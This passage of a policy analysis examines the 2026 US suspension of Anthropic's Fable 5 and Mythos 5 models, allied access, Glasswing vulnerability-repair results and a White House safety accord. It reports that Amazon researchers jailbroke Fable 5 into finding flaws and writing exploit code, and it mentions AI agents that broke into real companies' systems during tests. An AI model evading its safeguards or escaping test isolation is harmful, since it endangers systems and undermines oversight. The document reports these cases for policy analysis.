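Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In July a member of Congress asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about Fable 5's safeguards. Kessler would not confirm it and said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

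Amazon did play a part. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government acted after learning of their report.

Anthropic replied on the evening of June 12 with *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a law set out a fair and transparent process.

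*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic later tested other models on the same task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. If it is correct, though, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model, so the letter kept nothing useful from him in this case.

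Officials may have feared something worse than the reported jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a user who got past all the safeguards would have the full hacking ability of Mythos. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This is a good reason for caution, but it still applied in full on June 30, when the government lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

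The government also had a grudge against Anthropic, which it had put on a national security blacklist for refusing to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But officials held back OpenAI's model too, so revenge alone can't explain the events of June. A shortage of computing power may also have mattered. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, officials gave the shortage as one of their main reasons when the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout of Mythos earlier in the year.

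### Who lost access, and how allies responded

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that they could still use the company's older models, so Europe lost two products rather than the whole service.

The order affected some defenders of computer networks more than others. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, kept Mythos Preview because the letter named only the newer models, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The order was meant to disarm foreign spies, but it also restricted a US intelligence agency. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5, although the agency may still have had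 earlier versions. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

At the start of June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join Glasswing. The order cut it off, and by June 25 the EU was negotiating for access with the White House instead of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reported that the two sides discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but that Washington made no commitment at the time.

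Britain asked for an exemption and apparently did not get one. The evidence of a formal refusal is thin. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites an unnamed source in the *Telegraph*, who said there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Officials had indicated that they would probably lift the restrictions for every country at once, as they later did for Fable 5.

Allies had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Approved American organizations regained access first, after June 30. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not start testing the model until September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The US government was only partly responsible for the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic also spent months negotiating terms. By September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

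Britain's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release either. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organizations had received Mythos 5.1 (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). British officials suspected that American companies were aligning themselves with the Trump administration. Anthropic has not explained its decision.

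If those officials are right, the June letter changed a company's behavior even after Lutnick withdrew it. That change would also make the United States less safe, because the British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards and might have found weaknesses that American testers missed.

European governments began to prepare for the next cutoff. Britain studied how it would cope without American models, and the European Commission and ENISA started work on a plan for controlled access to advanced models. The plan includes a secure testing platform, which they hope to finish by the end of 2026. The platform will help Europe examine the models it receives, but Europe will still depend on American companies and officials to supply the best ones.

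### How the two restrictions compare

Both restrictions were denials. The table applies the five questions from the start to each of them.

| Question | Anthropic's restriction, from April 7 | The government's restriction, June 12–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind whoever imposes it? | Partly. Anthropic gave up public sales but kept using the model | No, although parts of the NSA lost access |
| Does it slow the spread? | Yes, by nine weeks or more | By less than three weeks |
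| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, through a public record of flaws | Barely, because the letter and the evidence were private |
| What do those shut out receive? | Repairs to software they use | Nothing |
| Does it survive a change in the leader's interest? | No. The company could end it at any time | No. Officials dropped it after negotiations |

Ordinary users went without the model's most dangerous hacking skills for at least the nine weeks between April 7 and June 9. Fable 5 gave the public most of the model's other abilities, but its safeguards, if they work, still withhold those skills.

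Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found, which lets outsiders check its work. Before a flaw is safe to describe, the company publishes a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the details. Once the details are published, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered them. The government has been much more secretive. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to publish the framework for reviewing models under his June order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

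Glasswing's repairs also protected people who never had access to Mythos. Lutnick's letter had no comparable benefit, and it interrupted the work of some of the people making repairs.

The restriction may also have weakened the government's voluntary scheme. Anthropic had shared Fable 5 with officials before the launch and apparently received their approval, but officials still forced it to withdraw the model three days later. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a company that finds a dangerous biological capability in its next model might now hesitate to tell the government. Kessler expects the opposite. When a congressman asked how he could get the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" to limit models. Either view could be right, depending on whether a company expects officials to find out about the capability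 anyway.

### Whether either restriction reduced harm

Anthropic's restriction could have prevented harm only if Mythos was more dangerous than the models already on sale. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It separately assessed Mythos's ability to find flaws in a system and its ability to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. An attacker needs both skills to break in.

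Epoch combined about fifteen tests of exploit writing into one index and compared Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was holding back, with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. If progress had otherwise followed the trend, the best models would have reached the level of Mythos in about November 2026.

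The evidence is weaker for finding flaws. The number of serious flaws made public among 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in model credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. One startup said that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, received five reports from Mythos, but only one described a real security flaw, which was minor.

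The best case for Glasswing comes from companies that repaired their own products. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. It fixed them before the public launch of Fable 5, which was the aim of Glasswing. Firefox users were safer as a result, though the extra money and attention may deserve some of the credit.

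Free software maintained by volunteers has benefited much less. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been fixed and that the company was asking the public to trust it.

The numbers have grown since then, but most reported flaws remain unpatched. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects on its disclosure dashboard. Maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12 percent. The dashboard shows nearly 38,000 possible flaws in total, most of which no human has reviewed.

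The security firm VulnCheck checked an earlier version of these records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). It found that Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard but listed only 202 in its ledger. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a sample as serious, but the software's maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Someone had already fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it competes with Anthropic for attention, but anyone can repeat most of these comparisons.

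In the roughly two months between that check and November 2, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 while its count of possible flaws rose by almost 12,000. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the flaws already reported to them. This estimate is rough because maintainers sometimes make repairs without announcing them and will reject some reports. But it suggests that holding the model back longer would have helped these projects only if someone had also paid for more people to fix the flaws.

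None of these figures measures how many attacks were prevented. According to the British cyber agency, attacks have risen since September, but the attackers used well-known weaknesses. Glasswing's repairs may have prevented a second wave of attacks on unknown flaws, or attackers may not have needed to look for any. GPT-5.5's release did not cause a catastrophe, which is some evidence that a public release of Mythos Preview might not have caused one either. Epoch nevertheless thinks that wide access to Mythos would have forced software makers to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

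The case that Lutnick's letter reduced harm is much weaker. Its clearest technical result was the new classifier, which blocks a technique that weaker models made unnecessary. Officials have not published an example of a foreign intelligence service using Fable 5, though they might keep such evidence secret. Defenders could not use the models for almost three weeks, and some allies went without them for much longer.

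The letter may have had a more useful effect on Anthropic's dealings with the government. On June 30 the company promised to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. These promises could reduce harm if the testers find problems before a launch. But the letter was only part of the reason for them, because some continue work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, and the June 2 order already included a request for early access.

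### The September accord

By the fall, the White House had turned from foreigners' access to the companies' own conduct. On September 29 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The accord calls for internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary.

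Officials met the six companies again in December, this time listing SpaceX in place of xAI, and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors will therefore start before the companies have agreed on the standards for the audits.

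The accord is a weak limit, but a mutual one, because several leaders have accepted the same duties. It also covers failures inside the developers' own operations, which the June letter did not address. Such failures were behind the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into real companies' systems during tests. Keeping foreigners away from the models would not have prevented them, but a competent auditor might have noticed that a supposedly isolated test computer was connected to the internet.

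How far the accord restrains the companies will depend on unsettled details. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. An auditor may be able to show that a company broke its own rules but have no power to stop a training run or a release. Any signer can also leave without breaking a law, although it would attract bad publicity and might fear the treatment Commerce gave Anthropic in June. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would make it harder to abandon.

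The commitments apply to the companies, not the government. Under the June order, officials can already get new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An auditor hired by Anthropic or OpenAI is in a poor position to check what the NSA does with those models.
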